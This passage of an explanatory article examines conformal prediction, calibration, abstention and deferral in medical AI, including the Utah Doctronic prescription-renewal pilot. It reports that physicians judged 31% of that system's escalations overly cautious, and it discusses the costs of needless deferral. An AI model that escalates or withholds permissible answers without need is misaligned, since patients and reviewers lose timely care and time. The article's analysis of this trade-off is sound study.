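By itself, GPT-4o predicted the right outcome for only 53% of the patients, because it predicted death for nearly everyone. It identified 93% of those who died but only 13% of those who survived. The conformal sets, which had a 90% target, still contained the right outcome for 90.4% of the patients.

The prediction sets reached 90% coverage largely by including both answers. In 67.1% of cases the set was "death or survival", which is always right but gives no information about the patient. The remaining third of the sets contained a single answer, and the published figures imply that it was correct only about 71% of the time. A clinician who was told that the system had 90% coverage could easily be too confident in a set containing only "death".

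Almost all the errors involved survivors. Coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who lived. Out of every 100 survivors, about 80 got both answers, 19 got "death" alone and one got "survival" alone. Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that a bias toward predicting death could be useful as an early warning, since missing a deteriorating patient is worse than a false alarm. The bias may be useful in an alert that prompts a nurse to look again, but it would be dangerous if the prediction influenced a decision to limit treatment.

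The calibration set had equal numbers of deaths and survivors, but about four in five patients in the original group survived. Patients from that group are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration set, and the 90% guarantee would not apply to them. If coverage for each outcome stayed the same, overall coverage in the original group would be about 85% instead of 90.4%.

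## Where the coverage guarantee stops

The intensive-care predictions met their 90% target overall but fell well short of it for patients who survived. The guarantee allows such gaps because it applies only to the average across all patients. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the total, but for only 45% of the remaining patients. Overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$, so a hospital that checks only overall coverage will miss the difference between the groups.

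### Average coverage and coverage for each patient

Statisticians call coverage averaged over all patients *marginal*. *Conditional* coverage is the coverage among patients with exactly the same data $x$. A method with conditional coverage at every $x$ would satisfy

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. Ranges with 95% marginal coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

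Something similar happens with skin images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but only because ordinary moles, which are common and mostly harmless, had coverage above it. Coverage for the other six conditions, including melanoma, fell below the target.

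### Why no method can cover every individual

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and related work by Lei and Wasserman prove that, without assumptions about the data, only uninformative prediction sets can guarantee conditional coverage. For numerical predictions such as blood pressure, the expected width of the range must be infinite. For a list of diagnoses, every diagnosis, however implausible, must have a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of being in the set. With 20 possible diagnoses and a 90% target, the average set then contains at least 18, as many as if the scores were random numbers.

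The theorem applies when patients' data are so detailed that no exact combination of values recurs. For example, if no past patient had exactly the same age in days, blood pressure and laboratory results as a new patient, the past cases cannot rule out that everyone within a tiny range of these values has some rare disease. The calibration set would almost certainly look the same either way. A method that achieves 90% coverage under every possibility therefore has to include the rare disease for this patient, and the same is true of any other disease.

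If patients with nearly identical data usually have similar illnesses, as doctors would argue, a method can come close to conditional coverage given enough data. But the guarantee then depends on an assumption about disease that the calibration cases cannot fully confirm.

A weaker goal might be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one such group, that group's error rate is at most $0.5\%/10\% = 5\%$. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this if it has to work for every group and every distribution of the data. Since sets with 99.5% coverage are usually very large, a hospital that wants useful sets has to decide in advance which groups it cares about.

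### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

The simplest remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) did this for six skin types, so that a patient's prediction set depends on past patients with the same skin type. The mix of diseases differed between the types, with malignant conditions in 15.4% of the images of the lightest skin and 9.6% of those of the darkest. The coverage guarantee holds within each group if that group's cases are exchangeable.

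Separate thresholds need labelled cases from every group, and these can be scarce for the patients at highest risk. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a single threshold for everyone with separate thresholds for groups defined by genes, age, education, severity of dementia and other attributes. They used models that forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease up to four years ahead. Across 68 combinations of high-risk group, dataset, model and target, the single threshold gave too little coverage in 44% and the separate thresholds in 71%. At least one of the two fell short in 57 combinations.

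A single threshold for all patients gives coverage below the target in a group whose forecasts have unusually large errors, and more data from the whole population does not help. Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct this, but not when a group is too small. With five calibration patients, the highest usable threshold is the largest of their five scores, which gives average coverage of 5/6, or 83%. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration patients. For people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate thresholds gave 58% coverage against a 95% target.

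Zhong and colleagues fixed most of these failures. They trained each model ten times, each time leaving out different patients, and pooled the left-out patients for calibration. They also never let a group's threshold fall below the common one. For patients with the most severe dementia ratings, this raised coverage from 83% with a single threshold to the 90% target, but made the ranges about twice as wide. Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee to roughly 80% for a 90% target, though observed coverage was usually close to 90%. For APOE4 carriers with severe dementia, with only about 12 calibration cases, coverage stayed near 91% against a target of 95%.

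Some newer methods do not require group labels for patients. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports smaller gaps between skin types without skin-type labels. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) has a similar aim, but also reports that methods which adapt the threshold to similar patients often produce much larger sets that vary from one random split of the data to the next. For written answers, the claim filter by Cherian and colleagues can provide separate guarantees for questions from different medical areas or sources.

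Mehrtens and colleagues also object that a hospital able to collect hundreds of labelled melanomas from each patient group might do more good by using them to train a better classifier. A case used for training can't also be used in an ordinary calibration set.

### What fairness studies have measured

Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, tested prediction sets with an 80% coverage target on skin lesions. They used Google's Derm Foundation, which converts skin images into numerical summaries, on one dataset of mostly white patients and another of Asian patients. In the mostly white dataset, most sets contained one or two diagnoses, and the right diagnosis was among the two most probable in 80% to 100% of cases for every condition, age group and sex. In the Asian dataset, that range was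 roughly 70% to 90%.

These results do not establish that the sets were fair. The study reports no coverage for each ethnic group, and a small set is reassuring only if it contains the right diagnosis. The two datasets also have different lists of diagnoses, so the difference between their results may not be due to ethnicity. The Asian dataset has no information about age or sex, so patients within it cannot be compared on either.

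In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) isolated the effect of patient identity by giving nine models 2,364 questions from the US medical licensing examination, with and without one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They measured accuracy and computed confidence from how much ten sampled answers disagreed. The table shows the changes for four of the models, in percentage points.

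| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy change, "heterosexual" | Accuracy change, "homosexual" | Confidence change, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 |

Confidence fell roughly in line with accuracy for GPT-5.1 and Llama, but GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate without becoming less confident. Religion alone usually had a smaller effect. Combining it with "homosexual" made some models much worse, though GPT-5.1 lost less accuracy with "homosexual" and "Catholic" together than with "homosexual" alone.

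The Brier score got about 30% worse for the two 70-billion-parameter models when the added sentence described the patient as homosexual. Part of this may reflect the additional wrong answers, since the score also tends to rise when a fairly accurate model makes more errors.

The problem persisted without answer options. GPT-5.1 lost 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, it replaced the correct explanation for a patient's kidney failure, cirrhosis of the liver, with HIV. Nothing in the case supported HIV, but the model's confidence remained high. Deleting such details from every record would be a poor solution because they are sometimes medically relevant.

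Conformal prediction can use confidence scores like Testoni and Calixto's, though they did not test it. If a hospital calibrates mainly on records that don't mention sexual orientation, the threshold may be wrong for patients whose records do.

### An unlucky calibration set

Even if every patient comes from the same population, a small calibration set can happen to contain unusually easy cases. The threshold will then be too strict, and coverage will stay too low for as long as the hospital uses that threshold. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, by Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), measured this risk on images of colon tissue, with a coverage target of 90%. When the researchers calibrated on ten images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

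That figure is almost exactly what theory predicts. With ten cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Future coverage is the share of the whole population with scores no higher than this threshold. It falls below 85% only if all ten calibration scores come from the lowest 85% of the population, and the probability of that is

$$0.85^{10} \approx 0.197$$

More generally, if there are $n$ cases with no tied scores and the threshold is the score in position $k$, coverage follows a Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution. For ten cases this is Beta(10, 1), whose mean of 91% meets the target even though coverage falls well short of it in one calibration in five. The next table applies the same calculation to larger calibration sets.

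| Calibration cases | Position of the threshold | Distribution of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46 | Beta(46, 5) | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181 | Beta(181, 20) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | Beta(901, 100) | under 0.001% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%. If a hospital uses a separate threshold for each group of patients, each group needs its own calibration set, so six skin types would need about 6,000 cases.

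A hospital with fewer cases can choose a more cautious threshold. With 200 cases, the usual threshold gives a 47% chance that true coverage is below 90%, though the shortfall is usually small. Using the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st lowers this chance to about 3% but makes the sets larger. This applies a guarantee that Vovk proved for a single calibration set. A hospital needs at least 29 cases for 95% assurance of at least 90% coverage, because even using the largest score as the threshold requires $0.9^n \le 0.05$.

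### New hospitals and new settings

More cases do not help if they come from the wrong population. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on microscope slides from three clinics and applied it to slides from two others. Coverage met the target at the original clinics but not at the new ones. It also failed when they kept the original clinics' images and changed only the proportion that showed tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

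Coverage can drop much further. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) evaluated models that predict chronic kidney disease. The target was 90% coverage. Coverage was as high as 97% on the original data but fell to between 22% and 25% on another hospital's records. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of the patients there, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. A clinician could not have told from the prediction sets that the models were failing.

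Coverage can also change with the model's settings, even when the patients and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature of eight small language models and the precision with which they store numbers. Operators often reduce this precision to save memory. On a set of general examination questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings and 63.9% when the settings differed. It fell to 50.8% for the worst combinations.

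Temperature can have this effect because lowering it makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose that at a temperature of 2, a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the right answer is the one with 0.3. Its score is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, which is below a threshold of 0.8, so the set includes it. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives the three answers about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The right answer now has a score of 0.89, which is above the threshold, so the set leaves it out.

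The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. None of the datasets was medical. But a hospital that uses a commercial model may not know when the provider changes such settings or replaces the model. If the hospital knows the possible settings, it can calibrate under each one and use the highest threshold, which protects coverage but makes the sets larger.

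### Reweighting the old cases

A new hospital may have many patient questions but no expert-marked answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to adjust the old calibration set to fit the new questions:

1. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists.
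2. A classifier learns to distinguish the old questions from the new ones.
3. Each old question gets a weight according to how much it resembles the new ones. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an old question an 80% probability of being new, its weight is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. At 20%, the weight is 0.25.
4. The threshold is then a weighted version of the usual one. The method also adds the largest weight to an infinitely high score, to allow for the unknown score of the new case.

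If all the old questions have equal weights, the method is ordinary conformal prediction. If a few questions have most of the weight, the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow, because few of the old questions are informative about the new hospital.

The method brings in the assumption that similar questions have similar scores. Let $\pi_i$ be question $i$'s share of the total weight and $d_i$ its distance from the new question. If $L$ limits how quickly the distribution of scores can change with distance, and the scores are independent once the questions are known, then

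$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha - 2L\sum_i E[\pi_i d_i]$$

The hospital can calculate the distances, but it cannot find $L$ without marked answers from the new setting. The result therefore describes when coverage will be close to 90%, but a particular hospital cannot use it to work out how close its own coverage is.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for 272 pairs of subjects. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and helped most where coverage under ordinary conformal prediction had fallen furthest below 90%. It made the prediction sets only moderately larger. The researchers have not yet tested the method on free-text answers.

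Reweighting would not help with a new guideline. When the recommended treatment for gonorrhoea changed, clinicians' questions about it could have stayed the same. The classifier would then be unable to tell old questions from new ones, and the weights would stay almost equal. Someone would have to mark the old calibration cases again, because their answers would still list the superseded regimen as correct.

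In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman lists several misreadings she found in medical papers. One is that conformal prediction gives individualised uncertainty, when its coverage rate applies to a population. Another is that the scores detect unfamiliar patients or protect against distribution shift. But the scores measure how poorly a diagnosis fits according to the model, and the kidney models show that a model can make confident predictions on unfamiliar data.

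Hullman also warns against describing newer methods as robust to shifts without mentioning their assumptions, such as which kinds of shift they can handle. But she thinks sceptics go too far when they dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest version guarantees only average coverage. Using a separate threshold for each group guarantees coverage within each one, if the group has enough cases and its population does not change.

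### Who decides what counts as correct

A guarantee based on a model's verdicts is only as reliable as those verdicts, as with the claim filter that relied on GPT-5-nano's labels. In the identity study, Testoni and Calixto used GPT-5-mini to mark open-ended answers, and its verdicts matched an intensive-care clinician's in 89% of the cases compared.

That is good agreement for a research tool, but the remaining disagreement can weaken a guarantee considerably. Suppose a system's answers have a guaranteed 90% chance of satisfying the judge, and the judge and the clinician disagree on 11% of them. In the worst case, every disagreement is an answer that only the judge accepts, so the clinician would accept just 79%. If the clinician also accepts some answers that the judge rejects, the figure will be higher. Even if the judge accepted every answer, the same rate of disagreement would mean that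 the clinician accepted only 89%.

A hospital can reduce this problem by having clinicians mark a random sample of the judged answers, or by using only clinicians' labels for calibration. Clinicians' labels are also imperfect, as the disagreements among annotators of medical hallucinations showed. Where experts regularly disagree, the guarantee amounts to a prediction of what a particular group of experts would accept.

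### Errors that count the same

Coverage gives every error the same weight. If five of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an aortic dissection, a system could miss all five, along with 95 milder conditions, and still have 90% coverage.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, with a stricter target for the dangerous ones. To decide whether dissection belongs in a new patient's set, the method compares the patient's score for dissection with the scores of past patients who had one. A target of 99% for this diagnosis requires at least 99 past patients with a dissection. If one in 200 patients with chest pain has a dissection, a hospital would need records of about 20,000 such patients. The stricter target would also put dissection in many more sets, and the additional scans to exclude it have drawbacks.

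The clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed described a use that needs this kind of asymmetry. Before giving a clot-dissolving drug to a stroke patient, doctors have to rule out bleeding in the brain, which the drug would make worse. A system for this purpose should seldom leave bleeding out of the set when it is present, even if the set often includes bleeding when there is none.

For written answers, developers can replace the count of false claims with a loss that reflects severity, in which a false dose might count as ten and a false date as one. The method by Cherian and colleagues allows this if keeping more claims never lowers the loss and an empty answer has zero loss. These weights can make the filter stricter about dangerous statements, but the filter could still delete a true and vital warning without penalty.

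### Sets too large to use

As in the intensive-care study, a system can reach its target mainly by returning both possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical classifiers that both have 90% coverage:

| Prediction set | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, correct | 80% | 0% |
| One answer, wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers | 10% | 90% |

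Classifier A could help a doctor, but Classifier B gives no useful information about most patients and is wrong whenever it gives a single answer. The paper's own experiment on seven skin conditions had a milder form of this problem. Most of the prediction sets included both benign and malignant conditions, so they did not settle which kind the patient had, the question that matters most for treatment.

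Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would immediately reveal the problem with classifier B. The usual guarantee does not control how often a single answer is right. For developers who want that control, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that let a system withhold some answers and limit the error rate among the rest.

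## Withholding an answer and passing the case to a clinician

A system abstains when it withholds an answer because its estimated risk of error is too high. It defers when it also passes the case to a person who decides instead. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug. If the system replies "5 mg (confidence 55%)", it has done neither, because the doctor still sees the dose and may use it. If it replies "I can't answer this reliably", it has abstained, and the doctor has to look elsewhere. If it sends the question to a hospital pharmacist, who works out the dose, it has deferred.

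### When to defer

The choice depends on the expected cost of each option. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is wrong and $H$ the harm that a wrong answer does. Answering then costs $pH$ on average. Deferring costs the review itself, $c$, plus the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes, which occur with probability $r$. The system should defer when

$$pH > c + rH, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > r + \frac{c}{H}$$

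Suppose a wrong answer does 100 units of harm, a review takes a doctor's time valued at 2 units, and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time. Deferring then has an expected loss of $2 + 0.01 \times 100 = 3$ units, so the system should defer whenever its risk of error exceeds 3%. This threshold rises to 21% if the harm is 10 and falls to 1.2% if the harm is 1,000, but it never falls below the reviewer's own error rate. Harm and review time have to be measured in the same units, so someone must decide how much of a doctor's time is worth spending to prevent a given injury, because an uncertainty method can't determine this.

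The rule also needs an accurate risk estimate. Suppose a system reports a 2% risk of error when the true risk is 8%. It answers because it calculates an expected loss of 2 for answering and 3 for referring the case, but the true expected loss for answering is 8. Over 1,000 such cases, patients would get 80 wrong answers, compared with 10 if the reviewer had handled them.

Overestimating the risk is a less serious mistake. A system that estimates a risk of 8% when the true risk is 2% defers, with a loss of 3, when answering would have had an expected loss of 2. With these numbers, a needless deferral adds at most 3 to the loss, while answering a case that should have gone to a reviewer can add up to 97. This is a good reason to lean towards deferral when the risk estimates are doubtful, as long as the loss from a review is small compared with the harm from a wrong answer.

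### Error rate against share of cases answered

If a system answers only when its confidence is high, it answers fewer cases but should get a larger share of them right. The *risk-coverage curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among answered cases (risk) against the share of cases answered (coverage). In conformal prediction, "coverage" instead means how often the prediction set contains the right answer.

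The three confidence scores compared earlier on ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, give very different curves. Score A ranked every right answer above every wrong one, score B was the same for all ten, and score C was calibrated and ranked the answers moderately well. The table assumes that the system answers the cases with the highest confidence scores first and breaks ties at random.

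| Share answered | Error rate, score A | Error rate, score B | Error rate, score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 27% |
| 80% | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The curve depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a system with a good curve can still defer too many or too few of them. Score A was never lower than 0.90. If a hospital read it as the probability that an answer was correct and deferred every answer with a risk of error above 10%, it would defer nothing and let all four errors through.

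In an early test of this approach, Google researchers had the language model Flan-PaLM answer each question 41 times, using a set modelled on the US medical licensing examination (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*). They withheld an answer if too few runs agreed on it. Accuracy was 67.6% on the full set and rose to 82.5% on the remaining questions when answers to 45% were withheld.

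Out of 1,000 questions, Flan-PaLM would then answer 550 and get about 96 wrong, compared with about 324 errors if it answered everything. The 450 withheld answers would include about 228 errors and 222 correct answers. These counts are approximate because the 67.6% came from a version with 11 runs per question. Agreement clearly helped separate correct answers from wrong ones, but the remaining error rate of 17.5% is far above the 3% threshold in the example. At those costs, sending all 1,000 questions to the reviewer would be cheaper. Flan-PaLM is also long out of date, and newer models answer about 90% of such questions correctly without withholding any.

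The rate of confident errors can fall even when the risk-coverage curve does not improve. In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) added recalibration and a confidence threshold to models that choose between answer options. They trained the models on one set of medical examination questions and tested them on another. Among questions that the researchers' rules classed as high-severity, the share on which the models made confident errors fell from about 21% to close to zero. But the area under the risk-coverage curve did not improve, so the method was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It mainly lowered the models' stated confidence, so the system withheld more answers. Hossain and colleagues report this themselves and add that a much simpler recalibration method worked just as well for calibration. They tested mainly older BERT-type models, which do not generate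 text.

### Leaving the choice to the model

A developer can also let a language model decide when to abstain, by offering "I don't know" as one of the options. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on 1,007 licensing-examination questions and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question came in four versions:

1. the original
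2. the original with an option to abstain
3. a version without the most informative clue, which GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed
4. a version without the clue but with the option to abstain.

Uncertainty here means the size of the conformal prediction sets. Adding the option to abstain usually raised uncertainty much more than removing the clue did. Part of this rise may occur simply because the sets have one more option to include. The weak response to the missing clue is more worrying, because a doctor who lost the decisive test result would normally become much less sure. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. In "thinking" mode, the Qwen models were slightly more accurate but abstained slightly less.

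For 49 of the questions with a missing clue, annotators then judged whether a clinician should abstain, and the researchers compared these judgments with what Qwen models had done.

| Annotators' judgement | Questions | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician should abstain | 38 | 5 (13%) |
| A clinician could answer | 11 | 2 (18%) |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model seldom abstains unnecessarily, because five of its seven abstentions (71%) were appropriate. But the annotators favoured abstention on 78% of the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have done about as well. Seven abstentions are too few for a reliable comparison, but there is no sign here that the model was more likely to abstain on questions where the annotators favoured it.

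The prompt may explain some of this, since its instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer" does not encourage models to abstain. The study included no models newer than mid-2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

When information is missing, the best response may be to ask for it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a patient who has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. One hypothetical system diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence before the patient mentions watery diarrhoea. Another asks about diarrhoea first, learns that the family fell ill after the same lunch, and diagnoses gastroenteritis.

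Suppose the risk of error is 8%, asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, and the reply would lower the risk to 2%. Under the deferral rule, asking and then answering has an expected penalty of 2.5, compared with 3 for deferring and 8 for answering at once.

To find out which scores could guide such a choice, Ren and colleagues compared 27 of them while revealing between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. No type of score was reliable across datasets. Scores that models stated in words did relatively well on two collections of doctor-patient dialogues but poorly on examination cases. The researchers' own method looks up the usual symptoms of the suggested disease and checks which ones the patient has confirmed, denied or not yet mentioned. With Llama 3.1 on one of the dialogue collections, its AUROC was on average 0.13 higher than those of the 27 scores. Checking symptoms this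 way is useful because a model can consistently give the same diagnosis even when it is based on one sentence of history.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to request renewals of about 190 medicines from an AI system made by Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the price at $4. Patients answer questions about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and the system then recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It cannot start new treatments, change doses or handle controlled substances.

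Fixed rules appear to drive the escalation. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system escalates when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. It also escalates if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can request a physician too. The agreement does not mention an uncertainty estimate, but it does not explain how the system measures complexity, so the system could use some kind of score.

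Unlike a confidence threshold, rules like these can catch errors that the model would repeat every time, because a mismatch between the patient's pill bottle and the database triggers a review however confident the model is. But a rule only covers problems that its designers anticipated and data that the system receives. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This matters for levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, because using it safely requires blood tests.

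*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that escalates cases based on an uncertainty estimate. The prototype generates five sets of possible diagnoses for a simulated patient and computes their semantic entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy is above 0.5, a supervising AI agent examines the case more closely, but no person takes over.

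The published formula is also flawed because it pools all the diagnoses before measuring their spread. If all five runs list the same three diagnoses, the pool splits evenly into three groups and the score is the maximum, 1, even though the runs agree completely. An uncertainty trigger is therefore not automatically better than a rule.

Utah's results for the first five months appear in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Converted to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

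| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This gives one point on a risk-coverage curve, with 72% of cases answered and a disagreement rate of 3% if one physician's approval is enough, or 9% if it is not. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same absent blood test. They also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board,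 describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

In later figures reported by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 renewals. We can't calculate an error rate from either figure without knowing how many renewals were reviewed and why most requests were not completed.

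The trial has also not yet tested whether escalation keeps patients safe. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but every renewal still needed a practitioner's authorisation. That was still true after seven months. Until the system sends renewals on its own, physicians are protecting patients from its errors, and the data show only how often its decisions match theirs.

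### What deferral costs

Deferring a case can harm the patient by delaying treatment. Utah's list includes apixaban, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and a patient who runs out while waiting for a review loses that protection. The deferral rule can add this harm to the penalty for deferring. If waiting adds an expected harm of 3 in the earlier example, the penalty rises from 3 to 6 and the threshold from 3% to 6%.

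Needless referrals also take up reviewers' time. In Utah, physicians considered 31% of escalations overly cautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, and Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Looser rules would move the system along its risk-coverage curve, and some of the newly approved renewals would probably be wrong. The company could estimate how many from the cases already reviewed if each case had a confidence score, but with fixed rules it has to work out the effect of each change separately.

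Deferred cases are also unlikely to be typical. Many are hard for people too, so a physician who is wrong in 1% of all cases may be wrong in 6% of deferred ones. In the example, deferring then costs $2 + 6 = 8$, and the threshold rises to 8%. Hard cases may also take longer to review, which raises the threshold further. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' error rate on deferred cases, since their overall rate could make deferral look safer than it is.

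Some patients have no clinician to be referred to. According to the Utah agreement, all but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have no providers at all. Doctronic can pass cases to its own physicians remotely, but a remote physician cannot draw blood. If the system cannot confirm a patient's identity or read the label on the medicine, it withholds an answer without passing the case to a clinician, and offers only an email address for technical support.

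When no reviewer is available, withholding an answer exposes the patient to the harm of going without one. If going without treatment has an expected harm of 20 and a wrong answer a harm of 100, the system should answer unless its risk of error exceeds 20%. Under this rule, the system would give riskier answers in a remote county than in a city. That may reduce harm overall, but it gives people with poor access to care a less reliable service. A state could reasonably decide to pay for more reviewers instead.

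### Wrong answers that pass the threshold

The system releases every answer that passes the threshold, including wrong ones. If the released answers have an average 2% risk of error, about 20 in every 1,000 will be wrong, even when the risk estimates are perfect. If the estimates miss errors that the model makes with full confidence, those errors add to the total.

Catching such errors requires a check that does not depend on the system's own uncertainty estimate. In Utah, pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a physician before dispensing the medicine. After the initial phase, physicians are also supposed to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the prescription has been sent. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

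Reviews after the fact come too late for some patients, and a small sample reveals little about rare errors. Suppose the system sends 1,000 renewals a month and 1% of them are wrong. A random 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten errors. If physicians find no errors in those 50, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.8%, nearly twice the 3% at which deferral was warranted in the example.

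## Why a warning does not by itself make care safer

A hospital that does not want its system to withhold answers can show every answer and flag the doubtful ones. Such a flag is a warning, and it prevents harm only if five things happen:

1. The system flags the error.
2. The reader sees the flag.
3. The reader takes it seriously enough to check.
4. The reader finds the right answer.
5. There is still time to act on it.

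Suppose an AI system drafts a discharge summary that tells a patient to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, a mistake that can kill. The system may give the draft a high confidence score and show no warning. If a warning does appear, the doctor may have closed the panel that contains it, or may ignore it after twenty false alarms that morning. A doctor who does check the draft may correct the number of tablets but miss the word "daily". Or the patient may already have gone home with the wrong instructions.

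Small losses at each step compound. If each of the four steps other than flagging succeeds 88% of the time, the reader resolves $0.88^4$, or 60%, of flagged errors in time. At 80% per step, the figure is 41%.

### How flags can lower the number of errors caught

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI-written answers, 50 are wrong. Without flags, readers catch 20 of the 50. A developer then adds a flag with a sensitivity of 70%, so it marks 35 of the errors. It also marks 20% of the 950 correct answers, or 190 false alarms. Only 35 of the 225 flags, or 16%, mark real errors.

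The result depends on how readers respond. The table assumes that attentive readers resolve 60% of the flagged errors and tired readers 40%. Both groups catch only 20% of the unflagged errors, because the absence of a flag reassures them.

| | No flags | Flags, attentive readers | Flags, tired readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught among the 35 errors that the flag marks | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| Caught among the other 15 errors | 6 | 3 | 3 |
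| **Total caught** | **20** | **24** | **17** |

The tired readers do no worse on flagged errors than readers without flags. They catch fewer errors overall only because they check the unflagged answers less carefully. When the absence of a flag reassures readers this much, they have to resolve at least 49% of the flagged errors for the flags to do any good.

Even the gain from 20 to 24 could easily be lost, because a reader who doubts a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. If that happens in 2% of the 190 false alarms, it creates about four new errors and cancels the gain. At two minutes per flag, the readers would also spend seven and a half hours checking.

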